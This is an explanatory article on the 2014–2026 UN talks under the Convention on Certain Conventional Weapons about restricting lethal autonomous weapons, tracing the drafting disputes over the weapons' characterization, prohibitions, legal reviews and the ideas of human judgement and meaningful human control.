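# Restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons in UN talks: the disputes over human judgement, predictability and reliability

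## The convention, its consensus rule and the making of the 2026 text

Governments use a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. People build it, set its parameters and launch it, but no person chooses the particular vehicle or soldier it strikes. Since 2014 states have argued about whether to ban or restrict such weapons, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties.

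In September 2026 the convention's parties adopted a report with a non-binding "set of elements" for a possible future instrument. The elements require control and human judgement, but references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed before adoption, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). In November the parties gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

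### How the convention works

The main text of the CCW contains only general provisions on scope, membership and amendment. The rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols attached to it. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two to join the treaty. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The parties, officially called "High Contracting Parties", normally meet every year. Roughly every five years they hold a larger Review Conference, which reviews the whole treaty and can consider proposals for new protocols.

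Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, is the best example of what the convention's process can achieve. The parties adopted it at the first Review Conference in 1995. It prohibits using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and transferring them to anyone. Several militaries had worked on such weapons before the ban, but none had made them standard equipment. The protocol does not prohibit the lasers that armies already relied on, such as range-finders, even if they blind someone incidentally.

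Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons like to cite the ban on blinding lasers, and the precedent is fair but limited. A blinding laser is one kind of device with one forbidden effect, whereas autonomy is a mode of operation that engineers can add to a drone, a missile or a naval gun, and some militaries expect a great deal from it. A ban would also no longer come before the weapons are used. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots, names Ukraine as a battlefield where autonomous weapons are already in use.

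### What consensus does to a text

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a text passes without a vote if no party objects. A single objection is enough to block it, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes, and the objecting state's military strength makes no difference.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government that dislikes a draft could let it through and then stay out. In practice, governments worry that the text might still affect them if they do. Türkiye put that worry on record on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. She added that Türkiye's acceptance did not make them settled customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whatever treaties they have signed.

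The consensus rule has most of its effect before anyone formally objects. On 3 September 2026 the Chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegations why he had removed a paragraph from the draft. His reasons are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session. Some delegations would not accept the verb "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He said that future negotiations might take up the paragraph.

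Governments that defend the CCW as the forum argue that it brings together states with very different arsenals and legal views. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the November conference, Russia said that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and the United Kingdom called the convention uniquely suited to the work, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Willing states have gone outside the CCW before, to write the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. The choice is therefore roughly between a stronger text without the biggest military powers and a weaker one with them. Campaigners who prefer the stronger text argue that willing states can agree among themselves and then put pressure on the rest, which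 largely worked for mines.

The convention is also struggling as an institution. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), three regional groups told the secretariat that they could not find anyone to chair that year's annual meeting. Uganda's ambassador eventually agreed to do it on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and have no general debate. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), the meeting consisted of half an hour of administrative decisions. The coalition attributes this to a deliberate effort to undermine the convention. The UN report records the lack of candidates and a reminder to parties to pay their dues, but no such effort.

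### The rules an attacker already has to follow

The law behind the dispute is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its central rules on attack are distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy gun at the edge of a village. Distinction means she may aim at the gun and its crew but not at the villagers or their houses. If she expects the strike to kill civilians nearby, proportionality requires her to weigh that harm against the concrete military advantage of destroying the gun, and to refrain if the harm would be excessive. The rule on precautions requires her to do what is feasible to check that the object is a gun and not farm machinery, choose a munition and a time that spare civilians, and call off the attack if a bus full of families pulls up.

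Each of these is a judgement about a particular place at a particular time. Suppose she instead sends a weapon that searches the area and selects its own target. She decides to send it at nine o'clock, and at 9:40 it fires at something she has not seen. The bus may have arrived in between. Whether she has still followed the rules depends on what she knew about how the weapon would behave there, how consistently it performs, and what limits she set on the area and the time. The later arguments about human judgement, predictability and reliability come from these questions.

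The parties' expert group recorded in 2017 that IHL applies to these weapons, and this has not been in dispute for years. States disagree about whether they need to write down anything new to apply it. Russia repeated in September 2026 that it has seen no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions.

### From expert meetings to the 2023 mandate

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, and met in that format in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is closer to a recurring diplomatic conference than to a panel of specialists, because it is open to every party, and states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups also take part.

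Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the group's reports year by year. In 2018 delegations had four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of human-machine interaction and existing law, or no further legal measures. They reiterated the same four in 2019.

The parties found it easier to agree on principles. The group drafted ten in 2018 and added another in 2019, and the parties endorsed all eleven that year. Under these guiding principles, IHL continues to apply, humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, and the interaction between human and machine should ensure that any use complies with the law. The principles seem to have required few, if any, weapons programmes to change, which is probably why every party could accept them.

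The group was supposed to bring recommendations to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but in three sessions that year it could not reach consensus even on how to record its own discussions. The conference sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* attributed this outcome to resistance from Russia, the United States and others. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block change.

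The UN Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) has the thinnest conclusions of the series, at four paragraphs. One recites the mandate, and another lists the options that delegations had discussed, which by then numbered five. The rest is general: the right to choose means of warfare is not unlimited, states are responsible for their wrongful acts, and the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. Eleven states had submitted a complete draft Protocol VI to the session, and the report includes it in the annex's list of documents.

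The 2023 report had more substance. According to Digital Watch's summary, states were to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, train operators, and not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. Such wording is useful in later talks because every party has already accepted it. In September 2026, In den Bosch defended one paragraph of his draft by saying it was essentially the 2023 language.

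In November 2023 the annual meeting of the parties gave the group the mandate that led to the 2026 text. The group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. "Elements" are parts from which states might later build a treaty or a declaration. The group was not instructed to write either. "Without prejudging its nature" left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group needed consensus both to formulate the elements and to adopt the report containing them. It was to meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference, preferably finishing before the end of 2025, but it used all thirty days and finished in 2026.

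The 2023 decision, as the annual meeting quoted it two years later, differs from the previous mandate in one small way. It omits the Sixth Review Conference's statement that international law "as well as relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group.

Vagueness about the nature of the instrument allowed governments with opposite aims to work on the same document. France urged delegations on 3 September 2026 to accept the draft, arguing that it was not a treaty, only a compilation of elements that could go into an instrument later. Türkiye said the next day that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Austria, which had joined the same consensus as France and Türkiye, argued the following week that the elements must now become the basis for a negotiating mandate.

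### How the drafts succeeded one another

In den Bosch chaired the group for all three years. At its second session of 2024 he proposed a "rolling text", a single draft that he would revise as discussions went on. He later described it as a synthesis of states' own proposals. It had five parts, which delegates called boxes. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025) lists them: a working characterization of the weapons, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability.

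The Chair revised the text quickly while the group was in session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes three papers from the Chair on the characterization alone, dated 3, 4 and 5 September 2025. The version of 18 December 2025 incorporated the results, and in January the Chair presented his changes to observers in an online consultation, covered in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). Delegations read the whole text in March 2026, and by the Wednesday night of that session the Chair had handed out new wording for the first three boxes.

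The UN Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) opens by stating that the group "provisionally found consensus" on its wording, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Delegations could therefore accept a sentence for the time being and reopen it later, so broad support for a paragraph in December did not protect it in September. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" and asked for a result with some effect in the real world.

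In the same month, the Chair said he could put the elements in the final report's conclusions or annex them, as the group had done with the 2019 guiding principles. According to the United Nations transcript, he did not then plan to include any recommendations. He put the elements in the conclusions, but the final report also included two recommendations, that the Review Conference endorse the elements and that it decide by consensus on the group's future work.

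UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the documents of 2026 with their dates and symbols. Together with the earlier versions they make this sequence:

| Version | Date | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text | November 2024 | Digital Watch describes a version of 8 November; Reaching Critical Will lists one of 26 November |
| Rolling text | 12 May 2025 | Follows the March 2025 session |
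| Rolling text | 18 December 2025 | Basis for the March 2026 session |
| Rolling text | 5 June 2026 | Last version before the draft report |
| July draft (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1) | 7 July 2026 | First draft of the final report, with the elements in its conclusions |
| 3 September draft (CRP.1/Rev.1) | 3 September 2026 | Revised report, one day before the last day of talks |
| Adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) | 4 September 2026 | Final text |

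Paragraph numbers change between drafts, so a number cited without the name of its draft can send a reader to the wrong provision. The characterization is paragraph 1 of the December rolling text and paragraph 25 of the July draft. In an August working paper on the July draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian body that promotes IHL, places the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34. After In den Bosch removed paragraph 34 over its verb, the old paragraph 36 became 35 in the 3 September draft, and a different provision became 34. The numbers changed again overnight. Paragraph 46 was in the elements on 3 September, but on 4 September Türkiye cited 46(a) as part of the recommendations.

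Several delegations treated the 3 September draft as the end of the negotiation. South Korea's delegate said that the group had arrived. Switzerland called the text a possible landing zone and a minimum, and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. Negotiators then made further deletions, in bargaining that ran past the last scheduled hour. The Chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that officially keeps a meeting on its final day. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of the 5th.

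The Dutch foreign minister then announced that 128 states had reached consensus, in a post that The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reproduced. That is the CCW's entire membership, and consensus means that no member objected.

### The states ready to negotiate

More governments became willing to base a treaty on the rolling text as it got shorter. On the last day of the September 2025 session, Brazil read out a statement for 42 states, of which 39 were parties to the convention and three were observers. They called the text a sufficient basis and said they were ready to move towards negotiations within the CCW, according to Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*. The signatories in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) include some states with modern armies, among them France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan.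 The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom are not on the list.

Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November 2025, bringing the total to 46 states. The number grew from over 40 at the start of the March 2026 session to over 70 by its end, after a group of African states and others joined. By the close of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

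Other published totals count different kinds of support. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument of some kind, which is a looser commitment than readiness to negotiate on this particular text. The ICRC says 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, made in a resolution that a committee of the UN General Assembly approved in October 2026. The Assembly can act by majority vote, but its resolutions do not bind the CCW.

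Seventy of the 128 parties are a majority, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot adopt a text. At the November conference, some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported, and the parties settled on "develop".

The treaty has one route to negotiations that requires a majority rather than consensus. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the others for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 parties, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in August 2026 in case the Review Conference could not agree on a mandate. By its own count, 66 parties already supported negotiations. But formally telling the Secretary-General that they agree to a conference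 is a bigger commitment than signing a joint statement when the United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty, and the majority would be lost if two of the 66 declined.

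## Which weapons and which law the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the elements describes the weapons to which all the other paragraphs apply. Delegations spent most of the first day of the final session on it, and the Chair put it on the screen again on the last afternoon. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate pointed out on 31 August 2026 that the paragraph does not prohibit or permit anything. France added later that day that a weapon outside the description would still be subject to IHL. Governments still dispute the wording because it determines which weapons would be subject to any additional rules that states agree on.

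### The description of a LAWS

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. The United States and Israel objected to "functionally integrated". Israel feared that it would cover sources of information that a weapon uses but that are not part of it. Russia wanted to be sure that the description covered systems spread over several units, with the weapon in one place and the command equipment in another. On 31 August, In den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together", which Russia and the United Kingdom could accept. Under either wording, a drone and a ground computer that chooses its targets form one system.

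The system has to perform all three functions. If software finds vehicles and an officer picks the one to hit, the description does not cover the weapon, because the officer has selected the target. Sari (2026), a legal paper on target selection, quotes another definition with only two functions, selecting and engaging. Norway told the group that it had made a big concession by accepting identification as a further requirement. Earlier that morning, South Africa had proposed inserting "positively" before "identify" to make sure that systems recognise their targets reliably. Norway sympathised but pointed out that weapons that cannot positively identify their targets would then no longer count as LAWS, although they are more worrying than weapons that can.

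On 4 September, In den Bosch read out an understanding of the paragraph, which the United Nations transcript of that afternoon reproduces. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. The paragraph therefore applies to a system based on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. He also put on record that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or primary function.

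China had made the narrowest of these proposals, which would cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its example of a system this would exclude was a device that marks or lights up targets but might kill someone in extreme circumstances. Israel and India preferred the plainer "designed to". Israel argued that definitions of weapons are based on design because design shows the intended use, and that states had already agreed to such language in the CCW's protocols.

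Protocol III already uses a test of design purpose, and the test has caused trouble. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. White phosphorus shells can burn people severely, but armies make them for smoke and illumination, and so can argue that the protocol does not apply to them. India acknowledged the disputes over the protocol and blamed the word "primarily". In den Bosch gave an older example, the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be very effective against tanks. Norway made the more basic objection that designers rarely build a weapon specifically to kill human beings. They build it to produce some kinetic effect, so a test of design purpose would cover little except anti-personnel systems. It would exclude an autonomous weapon built to destroy tanks, even though tanks have crews.

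States also disagreed about the word "lethal". Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States wanted the description to mention lethality, because the group's mandate concerns lethal systems. In den Bosch added "with lethal force" on 31 August. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama asked what this meant for a civilian who loses a limb but survives. In den Bosch answered that he needed the words to get consensus, and that subparagraph (b) protected Panama's position. Under (b), a system remains a LAWS even if someone uses it to injure people or destroy objects without killing anyone.

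His statement of 4 September supports that reading, because he said that "is capable of" also applies to "the manner of engagement". A LAWS must therefore be able to use lethal force, but it need not kill anyone on a particular occasion. Otherwise, as Norway noted, nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until it had fired.

### When a person has chosen the target

Subparagraph (a) deals with the human contribution to targeting. Under the December draft, a system remained a LAWS even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. The June version added that a system is outside the description when the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Norway called the new version "a marked step back".

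Most of the dispute was about the word "group". Pakistan pointed out that soldiers usually define groups by their characteristics, and Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. If that counts as a specific group, the description would cover very little, because a commander could name a type of vehicle, let the machine find and choose the vehicles, and still remain outside it.

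The ICRC, Brazil, Austria and others therefore wanted the text to say "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to pick out every object. Pakistan and Mexico preferred to drop the word "group" and say "specific target or targets". In den Bosch kept "specific group of targets". He argued that the ICRC's version would treat each member of the group as an individual target, making the word "group" redundant.

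Instead, he used his statement of 4 September to give the critics much of what they wanted. He said that a specific group is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation". If they name only a category or class, and the system decides which objects in it to identify, select and engage, the system remains a LAWS.

No delegation disputed the Chair's explanation when he invited comments. Only Türkiye spoke, and it said it would not discuss paragraph 25. But a statement from the Chair is weaker than words in the paragraph, so a government that wants a wider exclusion can still argue from "specific group of targets" alone. Future negotiators would do well to write the explanation into the text.

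### A missile, a loitering munition and a defensive gun

Suppose a frigate's crew detects an enemy warship, decides to attack it and fires a homing missile. The missile finds the ship and steers into it without further help. The crew has determined the specific target, so the missile is not a LAWS. Brazil said that delegations had written the exclusion to avoid covering such "fire-and-forget" weapons, which have existed for a long time.

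The exclusion probably also applies if the crew fires at a formation of five warships that it has identified and the missile selects one of them. This leaves a fair amount of the selection to the missile, but the formation is the Chair's own example of a specific group. The exclusion does not apply if the crew sends the missile into a stretch of sea to hit any warship it finds. Whether the missile fits the description therefore depends on the attack, although the Chair presented the description as a matter of capability. A defence ministry reviewing such a missile before buying it would be prudent to treat it as a LAWS if any planned use would make it one.

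A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack and then dives onto it. If its operator sets it to search a valley for any enemy radar, it is a LAWS, because the operator has chosen only a class of target and the munition selects the particular radar. Pakistan described a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period as the "paradigm case" for the group's work. The radar-hunting munition counts even though its target is equipment, since it can kill the people operating the radar. China's wording would have excluded it because its designers built it to destroy radars.

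The operator might also assign the munition one particular radar and let it circle for hours until the radar switches on. A person has chosen the target, but a bus may have parked beside it by the time the munition strikes. Ireland called this a loophole, because the operator's assessment gets worse the longer the weapon is in the air. Brazil proposed that the exclusion apply only if the personnel also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

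In den Bosch tried a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can specify exactly when a missile or torpedo will strike a moving target. The United Kingdom made the same point about mines and loitering munitions, and suggested referring only to the circumstances. That seems the best of the three versions, since it addresses the case of the bus without requiring an exact time. But the Chair's statement of 4 September, which explains the exclusion in some detail, does not mention time or circumstances. A munition that circles for days over one assigned target is therefore probably outside the description.

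A ship's close-in defence gun shoots down incoming missiles in the last seconds before they hit. Sailors would be too slow to do this themselves, so they can put the gun in an automatic mode, in which it fires at whatever matches the speed and course of a threat. In that mode the gun is a LAWS, because the sailors have set the characteristics of potential targets but have not determined a specific one. The gun could also bring down a piloted aircraft, so on a capability test its owner would have a weak argument that it is not lethal because it shoots only at missiles.

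Czechia had warned against this result and wanted the text to exclude air defences and the active protection systems of vehicles. Paragraph 25 seems to have no general exception for defensive weapons, but subparagraph (c) allows particular types to be excluded later. Some participants had already suggested an exclusion clause for such cases in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Norway saw little harm in covering these guns anyway, because they raise no particular concerns about human judgement. A short-range gun fixed to a ship would also satisfy limits on area and targets fairly easily.

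### What "shall", "should" and "must" do in a non-binding text

In a treaty, "shall" creates an obligation, while "should" makes a recommendation. A document like the elements binds nobody, so "must" cannot create a duty there, but it can assert that one already exists. A state without that duty will object to "must", while a state that has it may object to "should" because a recommendation makes the duty sound optional.

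The states taking part in the talks have different legal duties. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out many of the detailed rules on attacks, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties to it. They accept much of its content as customary law, but not all of it and not always in the same words.

Türkiye complained on 31 August that recent drafting had moved from "should" towards "must" in several paragraphs and to "shall" in one. It did not believe that most of the obligations under discussion had become customary law, which forms when states follow a practice consistently and believe they are legally obliged to. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States asked on 3 September that the text state legal principles correctly and make clear which provisions are not legal principles. Its delegate called this a technical exercise.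 In den Bosch, himself a lawyer, agreed that the group had to get the law right but warned it against too much zeal.

A small change to paragraph 27 illustrates the American point. The December draft said that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". In den Bosch removed the reference to technology because some rules apply only to particular weapons. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, does not cover mines.

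### Prohibited uses, and the deleted paragraph on manufacture

The December draft prohibited "in all circumstances" the use of LAWS that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. This provision became paragraph 31. Paragraph 32 concerns weapons whose lawfulness may depend on where they are used. Its December wording prohibited the use of LAWS if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances.

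When the radar-hunting munition is used over open sea, where the only radars belong to enemy warships, its operator has a good idea of what it may strike and what else the explosion could damage. Near a city with an airport and a weather station, she may have no idea which radar it will hit. Paragraph 32 would prohibit using the munition near the city. At sea, it would not require her to know in advance which warship the munition will hit.

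The rule has a basis in existing law, since Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if its effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singles out paragraph 32 as one that states must keep. In the ICRC's view, paragraph 32 and the paragraph on predictability and reliability together put the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Delegations later removed the references to predictability and reliability, so putting the ban into practice depends more on paragraph 32.

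Both prohibitions seem to remain in the text, but with a different verb. On 4 September, Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those "expressed as must", which suggests that "it is prohibited" had become "must not". The UN General Assembly also used "must" when it reaffirmed in a resolution that weapons unable to comply with IHL "must not be used". The change probably matters little in practice, because a weapon that states must not use is prohibited.

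The old paragraph 34 covered earlier stages in a weapon's life. Under its December version, states "shall refrain" from making, buying, storing or transferring any LAWS that nobody could use lawfully under IHL. They could keep or obtain the minimum number necessary for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them afterwards. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has a similar exception.

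Paragraph 34 would have added substantially to the text by covering the manufacture, purchase and export of weapons. The rules on attack restrain the commander, but they apply only after a company has built the weapon and a government has bought it. Because of this wider reach, parts of the paragraph looked like new law to delegations that had come to restate existing law. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September because neither "shall" nor "should" would work.

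Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia said it would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the intended buyer. None of the four blocked the report over it, and Brazil expected future work to solve the issue. The Chair's reason is understandable, but it is odd to drop the only provision on manufacture and transfer for lack of a verb. He could have written that states bound by such obligations must respect them and that other states should do the same. That wording would have been clumsy, but the group accepted something similar for legal reviews.

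### Legal reviews of new and modified weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The December draft repeated most of this language but put it in a list of things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected in March that Article 36 already makes these reviews a legal obligation. The coalition wanted to delete the introductory phrase and make the whole list the basis for legal rules.

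In August the Chair suggested wording closer to that of Additional Protocol I, and Türkiye said that it could not accept language from a treaty it had not joined. The Chair revised the paragraph again for the 3 September draft to take account of states' different obligations. On 4 September Türkiye listed the provision, by then paragraph 37, among those using "must". It accepted the word on the understanding that each state conducts reviews in accordance with its own obligations. The paragraph therefore restates an existing duty for parties to the protocol, while other states can argue that it adds nothing to their existing obligations, which may not include reviews.

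The December draft also had a separate provision on modified systems. Under it, States should review any further development or modification with "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This matters more for autonomous weapons than for most others, because a software update can change what a loitering munition recognises as a radar without changing how it looks from outside. The conclusions of a legal review of the original version may then no longer hold.

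Someone still has to decide which changes are big enough to require a new legal review. Developers may update targeting software every few weeks, and a full review each time would be slow, but a high threshold would let small changes add up unreviewed. On 3 September In den Bosch said he had used "material" throughout the text because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" does not seem much clearer, since it leaves the threshold to the state that owns the weapon, as "significant" did. Türkiye's statement confirms that legal reviews remained in the elements but does not mention modifications.

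### The narrowing to the law of armed conflict

Human Rights Watch says the final text removed references to design and development and narrowed the applicable law from all international law to IHL. The Chair described the text slightly differently when he presented the report the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the elements require control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict".

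The drafting history supports the Chair's version. In December the purpose of human judgement and control was compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". In August Türkiye objected to similar wording in the neighbouring paragraph 35 because it went beyond IHL. On 3 September, In den Bosch said that he had brought the new paragraph 34 into line with the preamble of the CCW, which every party had already accepted, and had adjusted paragraph 35 to match. The preamble refers to "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which is almost exactly the phrase he used a week later.

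Human Rights Watch is right that delegations narrowed the law the text covers, but it probably overstates by how much. Many lawyers use the preamble's phrase as another name for IHL. Others would include human rights law, since the International Court of Justice has held that human rights treaties continue to apply in war. The phrase allows both readings, which may be why both camps accepted it. For anyone who needs to rely on the difference, paragraphs 34 and 35 of the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) are better to quote than either summary.

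The clearest loss is law that applies outside armed conflict. The ICRC warns that police and other security forces could use autonomous weapons built to target people. Human rights law allows these forces to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. This is a serious concern, but the CCW was never going to do much about it, because the convention applies only to armed conflicts.

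The December draft instructed states to take its prohibitions and measures into account "in the design, development, and use" of LAWS. An engineer might, for example, build a maximum search time into the software so that a commander under pressure could not ignore it. If Human Rights Watch is right, that instruction has been deleted. Some work before use remains, since legal reviews should take place before a weapon is fired, and the Chair told the same meeting that the elements include measures for various stages of a system's life cycle. The deletion therefore removed a general duty to design for compliance but left particular steps in place. Together with the loss of the old paragraph 34, it shifts the text's focus towards the people who use the weapons and away from those who make and sell them.

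### Restating the law or adding to it

The American request for accuracy is reasonable in itself. If a consensus document states a rule too broadly, other governments can later cite it against a state that never accepted the rule. Soldiers also need to know which instructions are law and which are good practice. But an accurate restatement of existing law gives states no new duties.

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but did not want a text that "merely" restates IHL. It argued that a future treaty will need prohibitions and restrictions that go beyond existing law, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Sri Lanka and the Holy See asked for such a ban during the session. Austria argued for new rules on the grounds of legal clarity. Without them, it said, states would develop many different national approaches and interpretations, which could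 undermine the law they all claim to apply.

Whether restating existing law is enough depends on how clear that law is. A commander who launches a weapon at 9:00 must take feasible precautions for an attack that may happen at 9:40. If IHL already determines how much she must know about the weapon and how long she may let it search, an accurate restatement is enough. Russia takes roughly this view, and would leave the specific forms of human control to each state. But the rules on precautions depend on what is feasible, and governments can disagree in good faith about what that means for a machine that chooses its target later. Austria seems to have the better argument here, because an accurate restatement does not settle how the rules apply.

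Türkiye's lengthy statement of 4 September shows how narrowly a state could interpret what it had accepted. Besides its understandings on "must" and on legal reviews, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. She added that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industrial activity or require anyone to share source code or training data. Other parties did not endorse these understandings, which do not change the text for anyone else. Four days earlier, Türkiye had proposed an explicit clause that the elements do not create, alter or expand rights or obligations, which would reduce the need for delegations to append lengthy national statements.

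## What states mean by human control and human judgement

The elements adopted in September 2026 require "control and human judgement" when states use LAWS. The phrase is a weaker version of an earlier demand for "meaningful human control". According to the United Nations transcript, Belgium told the group on 1 September 2026 that many delegations, including its own, had started from that demand and that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise.

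### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on its own government's policy. A British minister had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. The group thought this promise meant little without an explanation of what the human had to know and do. An operator who presses the fire button whenever a screen prompts him controls the weapon in some sense, but he does nothing that a timer couldn't do. The group added the word "meaningful" to rule out this kind of control, and left states to work out how much more to require.

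Later accounts differ in detail, but most of them require the user to understand both the weapon and the place where she uses it. If an officer sends a loitering munition to search a valley for enemy radars, she should know which signals make it dive and whether the local weather station emits similar ones. She should also be able to intervene in time if something changes. Someone has to limit where the munition goes, how long it flies and what it may hit, and an identifiable person has to answer for the result. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that such responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control.

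Understanding is probably the most basic of these, because an officer who does not know what sets the munition off cannot choose a sensible area or time limit. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, Article 36 found much of what it wanted in the Chair's early draft, including informed legal and moral assessments and limits on targets, duration and area. But it found no clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its potential effects in the context of use. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, can leave a person making decisions in name only.

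Timely intervention is the hardest requirement to meet. An enemy can jam the radio link to a munition, and a ship's defence gun may fire before anyone can object. Some supporters of meaningful human control therefore accept tight limits on where and for how long a weapon operates as a substitute. If a munition flies for ten minutes over a valley that an officer has just been watching, the situation there has little time to change. This seems sensible, but control then depends heavily on the limits, and a government can relax them while still claiming to keep "meaningful human control".

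### A philosophical account: tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control without requiring anyone to operate the machine directly. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if the actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they can call their own. From this they derived two conditions for autonomous systems. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

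The officer with the radar-hunting munition wants to destroy the enemy's air defences, but she also has reasons not to kill children at a school or a radar crew that has surrendered. The munition responds only to radar signals. If the enemy moves a radar next to the school, the munition will dive even though her reasons may now count against the attack, so it fails the tracking condition in the valley. The same munition tracks her reasons much better over open sea, where there are no schools, which shows that a crude machine can track human reasons fairly well in a simple enough place.

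Whether the tracing condition is met depends on what the people involved understand. The manufacturer may have updated the munition's library of radar signals last week without telling anyone in the officer's unit. The officer would then understand the mission but not what the munition now recognises, while the engineers would understand the library but know nothing about the valley. Many people would have contributed to the strike, but arguably none would understand enough to meet the condition. A briefing before the launch could solve this, but the munition would still not detect the school.

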